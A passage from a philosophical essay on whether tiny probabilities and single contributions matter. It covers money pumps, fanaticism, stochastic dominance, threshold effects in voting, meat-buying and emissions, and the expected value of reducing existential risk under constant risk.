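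Kosonen admits that it is a problem to decide who belongs to the group, such as whether children, animals or intelligent aliens count. She imagines many planets, each with its own asteroid and a single defence system that will probably miss. If people on enough planets fire, at least one planet will probably survive, but if they consider only their own planet's chance, nobody fires and every planet is lost. Including the other planets in the group avoids this result. But then whether people on Earth should fire depends on how many distant civilisations face the same choice, even if Earth and those civilisations can never affect each other.

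A utilitarian may reject the repair. She can choose only whether to fire, and she compares what the world would probably be like after each choice. The 63% chance requires a million people to fire, and she can't choose that. If the others won't fire, her shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and if they will, it has a smaller one. Kosonen considers several ways to connect her choice with theirs. One is evidential decision theory, which tells a person to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the other defenders think as she does, her decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too. But if her choice is little evidence of theirs, the theory gives her no reason to count the group's chance.

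Kosonen's argument doesn't depend on whether the repair succeeds. If the repair succeeds, people who ignore small chances must still count shared efforts against existential risk, such as the $1 billion of AI safety work in her example, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If it fails, they are left with a view under which the asteroid hits. They can reply that nobody chooses what a million other people believe, so a bad result from everyone believing the view is no objection to one person's policy. That reply has some force for someone defending only their own policy, but much less for someone recommending it to everybody.

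### A money pump

Someone who ignores small differences is also open to a money pump. The example below puts numbers on a proof of Tarsney's.

Suppose a wheel has a million equally likely slots. Each slot gives the number of people a charity will save if the wheel stops there, and every slot starts at 1,000,000. Ana ignores any loss that has only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, provided that at least one more person is saved if the wheel stops anywhere else.

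A dealer offers to add one life to every slot and remove a million lives from slot 1, for a fee of one cent. Ana accepts because she gains a life in every other slot, and there is only one chance in a million that the wheel stops on slot 1, which now contains a single life. The dealer then offers the same trade for slot 2, and she accepts for the same reason. They do the same for every remaining slot. After a million trades, every slot has gained a million lives and lost a million, so the wheel is as it was at the start, and Ana has paid $10,000.

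Someone who maximised expected value would have refused to pay for the first trade, because it adds one life for certain but takes away a one-in-a-million chance of a million lives, which is also one life in expectation.

The number of trades the dealer needs depends on the threshold. At one trade a second, he needs 10,000 trades and under three hours with Buffon's threshold, but two quadrillion trades and about 63 million years with Monton's. Tarsney grants that such long circles are less worrying in practice. He still considers circular preferences a very serious problem, because the person prefers each arrangement to the one before and ends where she began.

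Tail discounting avoids circular preferences, but it can lead people to pay for something they could have had free, because a chance that is negligible today may not be negligible tomorrow. Suppose that Ben ignores chances below one in a million, and that he has one chance in ten of winning a prize. The winner can either save one life for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. If Ben wins, he will take the gamble, because its chance of success is above his cut-off. But today the chance that he wins both the prize and the gamble is only two in ten million, so he ignores it and regards the prize as worthless. If someone offers to remove the gamble for $10, he pays, because he then has a 10% chance of saving a life. He could have had the same chance for nothing by declining the offer and choosing the certain rescue if he won.

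Ben could avoid the loss by resolving today to choose the certain rescue and sticking to it. Tarsney doubts that such resolutions have much authority. Once Ben has won, he would have to act against his considered preferences merely because he used to have different ones.

### What each side has to accept

Like the view that very small chances may be ignored, expected value theory has strange consequences. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

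They imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and she dies shortly afterwards.

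If she accepts all the trades, Beckstead and Thomas would call her reckless, because she has given up a certain good for almost certain death. If she refuses one, she is timid, because at that point no gain, however large, could persuade her to accept a slightly smaller chance. With Monton's threshold, she refuses after about 35,000 trades, when a further 0.1% reduction in her chance would turn a ticket she values enormously into one she treats as worthless. To avoid both, she must say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four rules.

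Recklessness is also called fanaticism, and Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his objections is that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. The numbers below apply to a closely related argument by Kosonen.

Suppose that someone can save one life for certain or take a 20% chance of saving nine. Meanwhile a rescue is under way on a distant planet, and she can't influence it. There is a 20% chance that it saves nobody and a 10% chance of each number from one to eight. Suppose also that her gamble succeeds in exactly those cases in which the distant rescue fails. The total for both planets then has these probabilities:

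| Total lives saved | 1 | Each number from 2 to 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saves one life for certain | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| She gambles | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The rows differ only in that gambling moves a 10% probability from one life to nine. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Hardly anyone disputes this principle. But if the distant planet has no bearing on what she should do, the gamble must also be better when she considers only the lives she can affect. The same argument works for a chance of one in ten trillion, as long as success would save more than ten trillion lives. Someone who still prefers the certain rescue has to reject stochastic dominance or say that the distant planet affects what she should do.

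Tarsney describes a case in which distant events do seem to matter. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft to save a few people. The first works only if the universe is enormous and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. The second works only if the universe is small and probably has no other intelligent life. The two possibilities are equally likely. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second spacecraft, because intelligent life will then probably survive somewhere either way. If he is right, people may care about what happens beyond their reach, and Wilkinson's complaint is much weaker.

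The St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the early eighteenth century, is also a problem for fanatics. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the game saves 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value therefore prefers playing the game to any result it can produce.

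Tarsney turns this into a money pump against fanatics. Suppose Carla can choose between two tickets for a game with a blue coin. However the coin lands, the plain ticket saves one more life than the standard game, and the gold ticket saves two more. But if she takes the gold ticket, she may exchange it, after seeing the result, for a standard game with a green coin. Any result will be finite, so she will prefer the green game. She knows this in advance, so choosing the gold ticket amounts to choosing the green game. The plain ticket is better than the green game, so she takes it. But the gold ticket would have saved one more life than the plain one however the blue coin landed, and only her own later choice would have stopped her from keeping it.

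A fanatic can answer that nobody will ever offer a game with infinitely many results, or that no one can expect to avoid every such loss in infinite cases. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, while others raise problems for fanatics too.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes towards tiny chances of enormous gains. For example, a person may have bounded utility or may leave some of these comparisons unsettled. Tarsney rules out full fanaticism because of the coin games. He also rules out always preferring a definite gain to a sufficiently small change in probability, because that leads to circular preferences.

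Tarsney argues that, in practice, people are often less free to ignore the nuclear letter than this suggests. His argument uses stochastic dominance and the assumption that the value of the world is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, each counted equally. It also uses the fact that nobody knows how much value the parts of the world they can't affect contain. Estimates of how many animals are alive today vary by orders of magnitude, estimates for the past are even less certain, and it is unclear whether most of those lives were good or bad. Uncertainty about past humans alone amounts to billions of lives' worth of value, and including animals makes it far greater.

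Suppose the value of everything a person can't affect is uncertain over a range of about 10^14 lives. Her options can be compared by how likely each makes the world to reach a given total value. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that total by less than one life, and the chance of that is about one in 10^14. A gamble with an enormous prize makes the difference if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than the prize. For most totals, the chance of that is not much below the gamble's chance of success. If the gamble's chance of success is well above 10^-14, the gamble makes the world more likely to reach any given total, so it is better by stochastic dominance. This argument is simplified, because the result holds at the extremes only if very high and very low totals are not too improbable.

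Where this holds, tail discounters and people with bounded utility must also take the gamble if they accept stochastic dominance. A donor can save about one life by spending $3,500 on vitamin A supplements. On the estimates Tarsney uses, the same money spent on existential risk buys a chance of between roughly 10^-15 and 4 × 10^-12 of securing a vast future. He has already divided these figures by 100 to allow for the possibility that humanity survives the century but wastes its potential. The threshold of 10^-14 falls between them. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour the work on existential risk, but he allows for reasonable disagreement. If animals don't count, the range of uncertainty shrinks to billions of lives, the threshold rises to about 10^-9, and stochastic dominance no longer determines which option to choose.

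The threshold for signing the nuclear letter is much lower, because a minute valued at 50 cents is worth only about 0.00014 lives at $3,500 a life. Dividing that by 10^14 gives roughly 10^-18, and the signatory's estimate was 10^-13. Even after the same division by 100, his estimate could be several hundred times too high and signing would still be better by stochastic dominance, provided that the future at stake is far larger than 10^14 lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, the possible gain is small compared with the uncertainty, so stochastic dominance agrees closely with ordinary expected value, and signing passes as narrowly as it did in the original calculation.

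It is odd that the case for signing a letter should depend on how unsure people are about the lives of extinct animals. Someone who rejects Tarsney's assumption about adding up value doesn't have to accept the result.

Stochastic dominance also diverges from expected value when the chances are small enough. Tarsney's example is a person who might be carrying an undetected germ that could wipe out humanity. With enough future lives at stake, expected value could require her to avoid restaurants and concerts for good and wear full protective equipment to work. Stochastic dominance would require this only if the precautions reduced the risk by enough relative to the burden on her, which he thinks unlikely. If the reduction is smaller than that, raising the stakes makes no difference. Similarly, someone who gives the mugger one chance in 10^30 of telling the truth may keep her money, however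 many happy days he promises.

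## The view that one contribution makes no difference

Someone who gives weight to every chance, however small, may still see no point in signing the nuclear letter, because she thinks her signature has exactly zero chance of affecting anything. She believes newspapers and governments would have reacted the same way to one name fewer. People say much the same about voting, giving up meat and driving less. If they are right, Δp is zero, so the expected benefit of contributing is zero however large V is.

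### Shares and differences

The estimate of 10^-13 does not by itself answer her, because it is an equal share of the letter's total effect, which can be very different from what one contribution changes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows this with a pair of rescues.

In the first, rising water threatens a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Five people are free to go. One of them, Dora, could instead go somewhere else and save ten people on her own. If all five stand on the platform, each can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without Dora, so if she joins them, the ten people die and no more miners are saved.

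In the second rescue, only four people, including Dora, can reach the platform, and Dora could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so if she counts by shares, she should go elsewhere. She would then save fifty people, but all hundred miners would die. Parfit's rule is to compare everything that would happen under each choice. By that rule, she should join the second rescue but not the first.

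Counted this way, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, and the four figures add up to 400 although only a hundred people were in danger. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a more everyday example. If a debater wins by two judges to one, she and both of the judges who voted for her each made the difference to her victory. This looks like double counting only if we treat the figures as shares of one result, when each one measures the difference that one person's absence would have made.

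The estimate for the letter therefore matches the effect of one signature only by luck. Each signature was responsible for the whole reduction of one in a billion if the letter needed all of them, and made no difference if the letter had more than it needed.

Parfit stipulates that Dora knows what the others will do, and people seldom know that. Suppose that in the first rescue each of the other four is 95% likely to reach the platform, independently of the rest. (These figures are not Parfit's.) Dora makes the difference if exactly three of them arrive, which has a probability of

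4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.17.

Joining then saves 17 lives in expectation, so she should go to the platform. If the others are 99% reliable, joining saves only about four, and she should save the ten instead.

### One short of the threshold

The same reasoning covers any threshold case, in which the outcome changes only when contributions reach a certain number. Write T for that number, B for the benefit of reaching it and K for the number of other people who contribute. One more contribution changes the outcome only if the others stop exactly one short, so

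marginal effect = B × P(K = T − 1).

A contribution can make the difference even if others come after it. If a petition needs ten signatures to get onto a council's agenda and exactly ten people sign, the first signature is as necessary as the tenth.

The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each argued that this calculation gives the same answer as the average effect. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes all three and disagrees with them. In Norcross's version, each American who eats chicken consumes 25 birds a year, and the industry responds only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. A new vegetarian will probably change nothing, but she has a one in 10,000 chance of completing a group that spares 250,000 birds a year. In expectation, she spares 25 birds a year, the number she used to eat. Norcross admits that 10,000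 is a guess, but Kagan explains why the true figure doesn't matter. If every Tth purchase leads farms to raise another T chickens, a buyer has a one in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, so each purchase causes one chicken to suffer in expectation, whatever T is.

For this to work, the chance really has to be one in T. It is if the buyer has no idea whether everyone else's purchases will fall just short of a multiple of T or just past one. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, gives a more general argument. Suppose there are n people, including the one who is deciding, and she thinks every number of other contributors from 0 to n − 1 equally likely. Write V(j) for the value of the outcome when j people contribute. Her contribution moves the outcome from V(0) to V(1), or from V(1) to V(2), and so on, each with probability 1/n. In expectation it adds

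{[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)]} ÷ n = [V(n) − V(0)] ÷ n,

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The right-hand side is the total effect of everyone's contributing, divided by the number of people. It stays the same wherever the thresholds lie and however many there are. The argument does need a finite number of people. If infinitely many people each have a switch, and disaster follows only if infinitely many of them flip it, no single switch has any chance of mattering.

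Even when the marginal effect equals the average, it may be too small to justify the sacrifice. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham (2020) imagine a restaurant that flavours its chocolate mousse with a chemical that comes only from tortured puppies. The manager tortures one puppy for every ten orders. Jill's order therefore has a one in ten chance of causing a puppy to be tortured, and she should refuse the mousse only if the harm of the torture is more than ten times the benefit of having the mousse instead of an ordinary chocolate bar. They conclude that the appeal to thresholds can't condemn every contribution to a collective harm. That is true, but people who maximise expected value don't claim that it can.

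### A million other people

The argument now depends on how likely the others are to fall exactly one contribution short of the number needed. In the following example, which is not from the sources, a million other people can each contribute to a good result that happens if the total reaches a threshold. The table gives the probability that one more contribution changes the outcome, for two thresholds and three states of knowledge.

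| What she knows about the others | Threshold 500,000 | Threshold 510,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributes with a probability of exactly 50% | 8 × 10^-4 | 10^-90 |
| All have the same probability, somewhere from 49% to 53% | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| All have the same probability, somewhere from 0% to 100% | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |

In the first row, each person's decision is like a separate toss of a fair coin. Heads and tails nearly balance, so the total almost always lands within 1,500 of 500,000. Each contributor has a good chance of being decisive if the threshold is in the middle of that range, but a negligible chance if it is 510,000, which is twenty standard deviations away.

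In the other two rows she doesn't know how the coin is weighted, and thinks every weighting in the range is equally likely. In the last row this makes every total from nobody to a million equally likely, so each has a probability of about one in a million. In the second row the total could be almost anything between 490,000 and 530,000, so each total in that range has a probability of about one in 40,000. Moving the threshold by 10,000 changes nothing in either row.

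If success saves 1,000 lives, a contribution in the last row saves 0.001 lives in expectation, which is also the average effect if everybody contributes. With the fair coins, the expected number is either 0.8 or practically zero. Uncertainty about the other people makes the marginal effect match the average.

The total is harder to predict for real people than for coins, because people read the same news and follow the same leaders, so they tend to act alike. But the last row represents more ignorance than almost anyone has. Parfit warned, in a note to his letter, against assuming that every pattern of votes is equally likely. Her range of uncertainty must also include the threshold for her to have a non-negligible chance of being decisive. If she knows that each person's probability is between 30% and 40%, her chance of being decisive at a threshold of 500,000 is practically zero, however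 unsure she is within that range.

### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson thinks shoppers are usually in this last position. He imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest for heat. He would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000 this month, but he never has. A purchase would need a one in 5,000 chance of being the sale that takes him past 18,000 to add one shirt to expected production, and its real chance is far lower.

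How much lower the expected effect is depends on how likely unusual months are. Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that everyone else buys exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 10^-11, and one more purchase adds 0.00000006 of a shirt on average. Now suppose there is also a one in a thousand chance that the shirts become a craze this month, with every total between 16,000 and 20,000 equally likely. The expected effect rises to 1/800 of a shirt, which is still much less than one but about 20,000 times the first figure. Twenty years of ordinary sales would do little to rule out such a craze.

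Budolfson argues that the meat trade has the same kind of slack. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food factories and rendering plants, so a small fall in demand only adds to this waste. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow and to accept whatever price the feedlot pays. When conditions worsen, they may feed the herd less before they breed fewer animals. Those who lease public land keep as many cattle on it as their permits allow. These buffers are smaller than Richard's, but that doesn't matter as long as everyone can rely on them.

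He also imagines farmers who protect their sales in a society of utilitarians by breeding many more animals than they need and throwing the surplus away. Nobody's purchase would then affect how many animals suffered, so a theory based only on consequences would no longer give a reason to object to the purchases, even though the farmers had made things worse.

Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. If the industry reacts only to changes of a million chickens, a buyer is less likely to trigger a reaction, but the reaction is bigger. Budolfson denies that the reaction is big enough to make up for the lower chance of triggering it. Hedden answers that Budolfson is looking at too short a period. Ranchers may keep the same herd this year whatever the price, but lower profits leave them with less to invest next year, discourage newcomers and lead a few ranchers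 to switch to sheep.

Hedden's other reply is that shoppers lack the information that makes the T-shirt example work. Budolfson tells us Richard's sales history and the exact number that would make him print more, but nobody knows this about the world's chicken farms. Learning more would lower most shoppers' estimates of their effect, because most are nowhere near a threshold, but it would greatly raise the estimates of the few who are near one. In Norcross's example, if shoppers had perfect information, 9,999 in 10,000 would learn that giving up chicken spares no birds, and one would learn that it spares 250,000. A shopper who doesn't know whether she is that one should still expect to spare 25.

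A shopper's ignorance of thresholds and demand doesn't help if producers deliberately keep their thresholds away from likely demand, as Richard may do, because she could still be confident that the two are far apart. Hedden concedes this, but sees little reason to expect producers to do so in an industry of many independent firms, none of which controls world production.

Budolfson and Hedden describe how farmers decide, but neither gives a measured figure for how far production falls when people buy less. The case against buying a factory-farmed chicken may not need a precise figure. Hedden supposes that one chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure that people get from eating a hundred. If so, the expected suffering from buying a chicken outweighs the pleasure even if the purchase adds only 0.01 chickens to expected production. Budolfson says at one point that the expected effect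 is closer to zero than to the average effect, but that would be true of an effect of 0.3 chickens. To answer Hedden's argument, he needs his stronger claim that the chance of affecting production is nearly infinitesimal, and his description of cattle ranching doesn't establish that.

His example of electricity is weaker still. He argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no effect on how much power the generators produce, because the change is too small to detect. But a grid stores very little energy, so generators have to produce the energy a lamp uses as it uses it. When the lamp is off, they burn slightly less fuel, even if no operator notices the change.

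Chappell argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers give a shopper confidence only if total consumption is steady. Someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has reason to suspect that others are too, and can't be sure how many will follow through.

Chappell also asks how many people would change their habits if morality required it, and compares that number with the number needed to use up the buffer. If too few are willing, even all of them together can't make a difference, so the group's failure to do so is no objection to the theory. If enough are willing, nobody can be confident that the buffer won't be used up, so each of them has a real chance of making the difference.

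A large enough group restores a person's chance of making a difference only if she doesn't already expect the others to do nothing. Ten million people might be willing to give up chicken if they had reason to, while each knows that only a few thousand will. Each is then right that her own choice will change nothing, although ten million choices would. If they all expected one another to act, each might be right to act as well.

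### Votes and car journeys

Elections are the clearest example of how the chance of making a difference depends on what people know, because voters can use polls to estimate how close the race is. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and polls suggest the better candidate will get between 48% and 53% of the vote. Her total could take about 250,000 different values, so one more vote has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of deciding the state. If the state has a 1 in 50 chance of deciding the presidency, that vote has about a 1 in 12.5 million chance of deciding the presidency. If polls instead put her between 55% and 60%, one more vote has almost no chance of changing the result.

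In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin (2012) used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election to estimate a voter's chance of deciding it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state's electoral votes by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American voter's chance came to about 1 in 60 million. This is somewhat more favourable to voting than Parfit's example, in which a voter in a large marginal state had a 1 in 100 million chance.

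The United States had about 300 million people in 2008. With that population and the newer estimate, Parfit's formula gives a vote an expected benefit of five times the benefit to the average American. If voting costs $30, it is worthwhile when the better candidate would bring the average American more than $6. A voter who is only 75% sure which candidate is better should halve the expected benefit, because she has a one in four chance of doing equal harm. The benefit to the average American would then have to exceed $12.

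This doubt about the candidates is separate from the doubt about making a difference, and Chappell complains that people conflate the two. Someone who says that her vote won't count, and then defends herself by saying that the candidates are equally bad, has switched to a different argument. The second argument would apply equally if hers were the only vote.

People who emit greenhouse gases have no running count to watch. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends driving a fuel-hungry car for fun on a Sunday afternoon, arguing that no single driver emits enough to cause harm. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks also assumes that one driver who stays home prevents no harm. But he notes, citing the philosopher John Nolt, that an affluent person's lifetime emissions do cause substantial harm.

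It is difficult to believe both that many acts together do harm and that none of them makes a difference. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in a passage that Budolfson quotes, observed that the effect of many acts is the sum of what the first adds alone, what the second adds to the first, and so on. If 20,000 car journeys together do harm, at least some of them must add to it. A driver who can't tell which ones do should expect each to add a 20,000th of the total.

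Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reports John Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does $1 worth of harm in expectation. That is far from zero, and a million such drives would do $1 million of expected harm. But for a driver who would gladly pay $5 for the outing, the benefit could still outweigh the expected harm, so a real effect need not be a decisive reason to stay at home.

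There are not even estimates of this kind for open letters, but the
number of signatures varies widely. The nuclear letter has 998, while the Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 for a letter on artificial intelligence that it published the following March. Suppose an early signatory thought every total up to 32,000 was equally likely, and that the letter would achieve all of its assumed one-in-a-billion reduction in risk once it reached some threshold in that range. Her signature then lowers the risk by 10^-9 ÷ 32,000, or about 3 × 10^-14. At the prices used for the original estimate, this is worth about 88 cents, which is still more than the 50 cents her minute costs. If the letter actually needed 50,000 names, her signature had no effect and the minute was wasted.

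When the total will probably fall far short, finding other people may be worth more than contributing. Someone who signs a letter and brings in 1,000 other signatures makes the difference if the letter would otherwise have fallen short by between 1 and 1,001 names. Hindriks argues that people can have a duty to mobilise others when too few are willing. On his account, people have a duty to contribute only if success is likely enough, and how likely it must be depends on the stakes. Shoppers who have spent an hour looking for a child's lost teddy bear may give up, but they must keep looking if the child is lost, even though the chance of success is the same.

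### Differences too small to feel

An election has a winner and a loser, so at some point one more vote changes the result. Other goods seem to build up without any such point. In a note to his letter, Parfit adapts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Many wounded men lie in the desert, and many people each have a pint of water to give. If each donor carries a pint to one man, much of it evaporates on the way. Pouring all the pints into a water-cart prevents this, so every man gets more to drink, but each donor's pint then reaches each man as a single drop, too little for him to notice. Anyone who says that imperceptible benefits don't count must say that every donor who uses the cart wastes her water, even though the cart is better for all the men.

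In the philosopher Julia Nefsky's version of the case, which Venkatesh quotes, 10,000 donors each give a pint of water to be shared equally among 10,000 thirsty men. One way to value a pint is to multiply the good done by one drop by 10,000. If a full pint relieves one man's thirst and each drop does a ten-thousandth of that, then a pint shared among all the men does as much good as relieving one man completely. Nefsky rejects this calculation. She thinks one drop is too little to change how any man feels, and that no pint has even a small chance of tipping the men from thirst into relief, because there is no sharp line between the two.

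Nefsky's critics say that if no pint makes a difference, then 10,000 pints can't either. She recognises this as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. She replies that nobody has solved the puzzle, so it can't refute her view in particular.

Hedden thinks he doesn't need a solution. He uses another of Parfit's cases, in which many people each have a switch that slightly increases the current through a victim. The victim feels nothing with every switch off and is in agony with every switch on, but he can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart. Hedden points out that "exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it plainly isn't. So at least one switch makes the pain worse,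 whether or not the victim can say which.

Hedden argues that pain could get worse without the sufferer being able to tell. He asks us to imagine an animal that feels pain but can't make judgements about its own feelings. It can't tell any of its pains apart, yet nobody would say that its mild and severe pains matter equally. He seems right that failing to detect a difference doesn't show there is none. A donor who accepts this and doesn't know how many others will give can go back to calculating the expected value of a contribution.

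Hedden raises a harder case for his own view. Philosophers say that two outcomes are on a par when neither is better than the other but they are not exactly equally good. Someone may find a job in philosophy neither better nor worse than one in journalism, and still feel the same after the philosophy department offers another $100. If the jobs had been exactly equally good, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job better. Suppose that each switch makes the victim's pain a little stronger but also changes its kind, from throbbing to burning or back. Neighbouring settings may all be on a par. If so, no single switch makes things worse, although all of them together take the victim from almost no pain to agony.

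Two rules for such choices give opposite answers. Miriam Schoenfield's rule allows a person to flip the switch, since she knows that doing so won't make the outcome worse. Prospectism allows an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons with numbers. If she thinks every number of other flippers equally likely, the values in the middle cancel out as they did before, leaving the difference between agony and almost no pain, divided by the number of people. That difference counts against flipping whichever numbers she uses, so Prospectism forbids it. This result again depends on her uncertainty, because Prospectism would also let her flip if she knew exactly how many others would.

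Hedden suggests that climate change may be a case of this sort, since an extra tonne of carbon makes some people slightly worse off and others slightly better off. Existential catastrophe mostly isn't such a case, because humanity either survives or it doesn't, and if a letter or a vote affects the outcome, it does so by changing somebody's decision.

Nefsky also objects to counting tiny differences. Suppose that a thousand torturers each add a fifth of a barely noticeable amount of pain to the same victim, and each gets a pleasant massage in return. Every torturer seems to do more good than harm. Chappell answers that a tiny pain can outweigh a massage if it lasts for decades. And if each massage does outweigh the pain added in exchange for it, then a thousand massages outweigh all the pain, so the theory implies that the whole arrangement is acceptable too. Anyone who finds the whole arrangement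 appalling should doubt that the massages outweigh the pain.

Nefsky thinks a person can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided that her help isn't superfluous, so she doesn't conclude that the donors may keep their water. She illustrates the proviso with two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars at $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and a third has a quarter. The two notes buy three bars and the quarter buys nothing more, so its owner has little or no reason to put it in.

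In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) agree that helping matters but argue that the reason to help must be proportional to the expected benefit. In their example, a worker can help to organise a union on the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. A childcare bill has a 50% chance of passing, and three people will come forward if it passes, but nobody will if it fails. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join her.

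Whichever shift she chooses, her side has an even chance of winning. But the day shift will have either enough organisers without her or too few even with her, while on the night shift she may well be the last of the four needed. She should obviously choose the night shift, because she is more likely to make a difference there. If Nye and colleagues are right, even someone who signs a letter to help, rather than to decide the outcome, still has to consider how likely her signature is to matter.

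### When someone else would do it anyway

A contribution can also make no difference because another person would otherwise have made it. Venkatesh argues that appealing to expected value fails in such cases, even if it answers every argument about tiny effects. In his example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another chemist will take it if he refuses. The job has large effects, but the research goes ahead whatever George decides. The probability that his decision changes the harm is therefore zero, and so is the expected difference it makes.

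Usually a replacement is likely but not certain. If there is an 80% chance that an equally able chemist would step in, George's refusal prevents a fifth of the harm in expectation. The replacement might also be more eager than George and do more dangerous work, in which case George could reduce the harm by taking the job.

Aylsworth and Pham give a two-person version in which the right choice depends on probabilities. Jack and Jill can each help to kill an animal and have a meat meal, and the animal dies if either of them does. They both prefer the meat meal to a vegan one, but the harm to the animal is greater than their two gains combined. If Jack is certain to kill, Jill would give up the better meal without preventing any harm. If he is certain to abstain, she should abstain too. If she gives him an even chance of killing, abstaining prevents half the harm in expectation. That is more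 than her gain from the meat, because the whole harm is more than both their gains, so she should abstain.

Venkatesh thinks replacement greatly weakens the case for cutting one's own emissions. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a fixed number of emission permits, which firms buy and sell. When a household uses less fuel, its suppliers need fewer permits, so other firms can buy the spare permits and emit the same amount. Something similar would happen if people were eventually going to burn all the world's fossil fuel, since someone else would burn the fuel that one driver saved.

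Broome doesn't claim that other people will emit everything a driver saves. Many emissions need no permit, some fuel may stay in the ground, and slower warming may itself do less harm. But if other people replaced 60% of what a driver saved, Broome's $1 figure would fall to 40 cents. Some environmentalists avoid the problem by buying permits and never using them, which lowers the total that everyone else can emit.

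Competition has the same effect in the clothing trade, an example Venkatesh takes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. A factory owner who raised wages might lose orders to a harsher rival, leaving the workers' conditions no better. Venkatesh, who is sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, takes such cases as a reason to revise the theory and look for political solutions. Someone who doesn't want to revise it can point to another of Parfit's examples, in which a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If somebody else is certain to save the life and nobody else can save the arm, the rescuer should save the arm, even though saving a life sounds like the greater good.

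Signatures are harder to replace than jobs, because a letter usually has room for every name. But if an advertisement has space for only fifty scientists, the one who takes the last place may just be keeping out a colleague. Donations to reduce existential risk fall between signatures and jobs. If one donor fills a gap that another was about to fill, the charity ends up with the same amount, and the effect of the gift is whatever the second donor does with the money instead.

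## The view that the stakes are overestimated

Estimates of 10^16 or more future lives assume that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will probably last for millions of years. David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He grants that future people count as much as present ones and that expected value is the right measure, but argues that a high risk of catastrophe, if it persists, also shortens the future humanity can expect.

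### A future with constant risk

Thorstad starts from a simple model from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. Any such catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

Write W for the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, the century adds v, and humanity then faces the same prospects as before, which are again worth W. So

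W = (1 − r) × (v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is a constant 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. A constant risk lowers the value of the future this much because humanity must survive it every century. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting another 1,000 years is about 11%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 is about two in ten billion.

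Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v + W, which works out at v ÷ r. The action therefore adds

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. At 20%, halving it removes ten times as much risk, but the future it protects is a tenth as long, so the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century, however long the future might be.

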